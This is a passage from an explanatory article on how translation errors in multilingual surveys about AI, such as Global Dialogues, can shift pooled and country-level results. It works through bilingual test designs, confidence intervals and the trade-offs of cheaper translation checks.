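| | Agree with Version B | Disagree with Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with Version A | 164 | 44 |
| Disagree with Version A | 24 | 168 |

208 people (52%) agree with Version A and 188 (47%) agree with Version B, a difference of 5 points. Only the 68 people who changed their answer contribute to this difference. Its standard error is √(68 − (44 − 24)²/400)/400, or about 2.0 points, and its confidence interval runs from 1 to 9 points.

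Subtracting the 5 points from the original 12 leaves 7. Combining the errors of both estimates gives this figure a standard error of √(2.2² + 2.0²), or about 3.0 points.

| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap between countries | 12 points | 8 to 16 |
| Difference between versions | 5 points | 1 to 9 |
| Remaining gap | 7 points | 1 to 13 |

People in Country A probably agree more than people in Country B, but the true difference could be negligible or larger than the original gap. The remaining 7 points may also include differences in response style or in the samples.

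The project could instead give each bilingual person only one version, chosen at random. This would keep people from repeating their first answer on the second version, but the project would need about 2,400 people to estimate the difference as precisely as it could with 400 people who answer both.

The confidence intervals also hold only if bilingual people react to the wording as everyone else does. If people who speak only one language react twice as strongly, the versions account for 10 of the 12 points, leaving 2. If they react half as strongly, the versions account for 2.5, leaving 9.5. In the footbridge experiments, bilingual students' reactions were a poor guide to the gap between native speakers. A project can reduce this risk by recruiting bilinguals in both countries and checking whether the two groups give similar results.

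In Meta's survey, half of the participants in India answered in Hindi and half in English, according to their preference. With little extra effort, the researchers could have identified those who were comfortable in both languages and assigned them one at random. This would have tested the Hindi version against the English one within a single country.

### When a project pools the answers

Many projects aim to produce a single figure for everyone. If the two countries in the example are weighted equally, 52% of people agree that the assistant should follow the instructions, and a developer might treat that as a majority.

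The bilingual participants' answers show that Version A attracts 5 points more support than Version B, but not which version needs correcting. The remaining gap between the countries is 7 points whichever version is corrected, but the pooled figure depends heavily on that choice.

| | Country A | Country B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 58% | 46% | 52% |
| Corrected, if Version A is too easy to agree with | 53% | 46% | 49.5% |
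| Corrected, if Version B is too hard to agree with | 58% | 51% | 54.5% |

Correcting Version A turns the majority into a minority, while correcting Version B makes the majority larger. A bilingual sample can't show which version needs correcting, so the project has to check both against the original English and ask people what each version meant to them.

An error in one language version shifts the pooled figure by the size of the error multiplied by the share of participants who read that version, here 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 points. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 20,000 participants would cut the sampling margin from about 2.2 points to 0.7 but would not reduce this error. In Global Dialogues, each region's share of participants matches its share of the world's population, so an error in a widely spoken language has a larger effect.

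Other ways of combining answers can be more sensitive to a poor translation. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* mentions "bridging-based" aggregation, which favours statements with support across different groups. If a method scored each statement by its lowest support in any country, the statement in the example would score 46%, and correcting Version B would raise the score to 51%. With seven languages, one poor translation would be enough to give a low score to a statement that people everywhere support.

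### Are light checks enough?

Careful translation takes time and money that small projects may not have. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report*, in-person deliberative polls cost one to two million dollars and global assemblies more than ten million. The first Global Dialogues pilot cost 10 to 100 times less, and it reached 1,200 people in 68 countries with forty questions in eight languages. Banks says a dialogue now takes one to two weeks from writing the questions to preliminary results, compared with three to six months for traditional research on that scale. If full translation checks had made the project too slow or expensive to run, AI companies would have had less evidence about opinion outside the countries where they work.

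Many results would also hold despite a fairly serious translation error. Banks reports that 71% of participants felt AI had already made their lives better. If half of them had read a faulty translation, it would have had to raise agreement in that half by 42 points to create the majority. By contrast, 55% were concerned about forming intimate connections with AI, and an error of 10 points in half of the sample could have created that majority. The word "intimate" could plausibly cause such an error, because *relaciones íntimas*, a possible Spanish translation, usually refers to sex.

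Light checks are most likely to miss translation errors that read naturally, and these errors are harder to fix when a project repeats its questions. Global Dialogues asks some questions in every round, so, as with the World Values Survey, correcting a translation can make results harder to compare over time. AI companies use the data to test whether their models match public values, and their staff may never see the wording that participants answered.

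With full team translation, reviewing forty questions in seven translations would take about 60 hours of meetings at the European Social Survey's pace of four or five new items an hour. That would be hard to fit into a two-week schedule but would cost far less than a deliberative poll. A project could use team translation once for the questions it plans to repeat and lighter checks for the rest. Publishing every language version with the data would cost almost nothing and would let native speakers find mistakes the project missed.

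A project with little time can first check the translations for questions with results close to 50% and for the languages that most participants use. To reverse a majority, a translation error has to be larger than the result's distance from 50% divided by the language's share of the sample. If a result is 55%, an error in a language used by 5% of participants could never reverse it, because the error would have to be more than 100 points. A project that followed only this rule would neglect its smallest language groups, and machine translation is often least reliable for languages with little text online. If the project also reports results by country or language, it has to apply the same test within each group, where a 5-point error in a small language matters as much as one in English.
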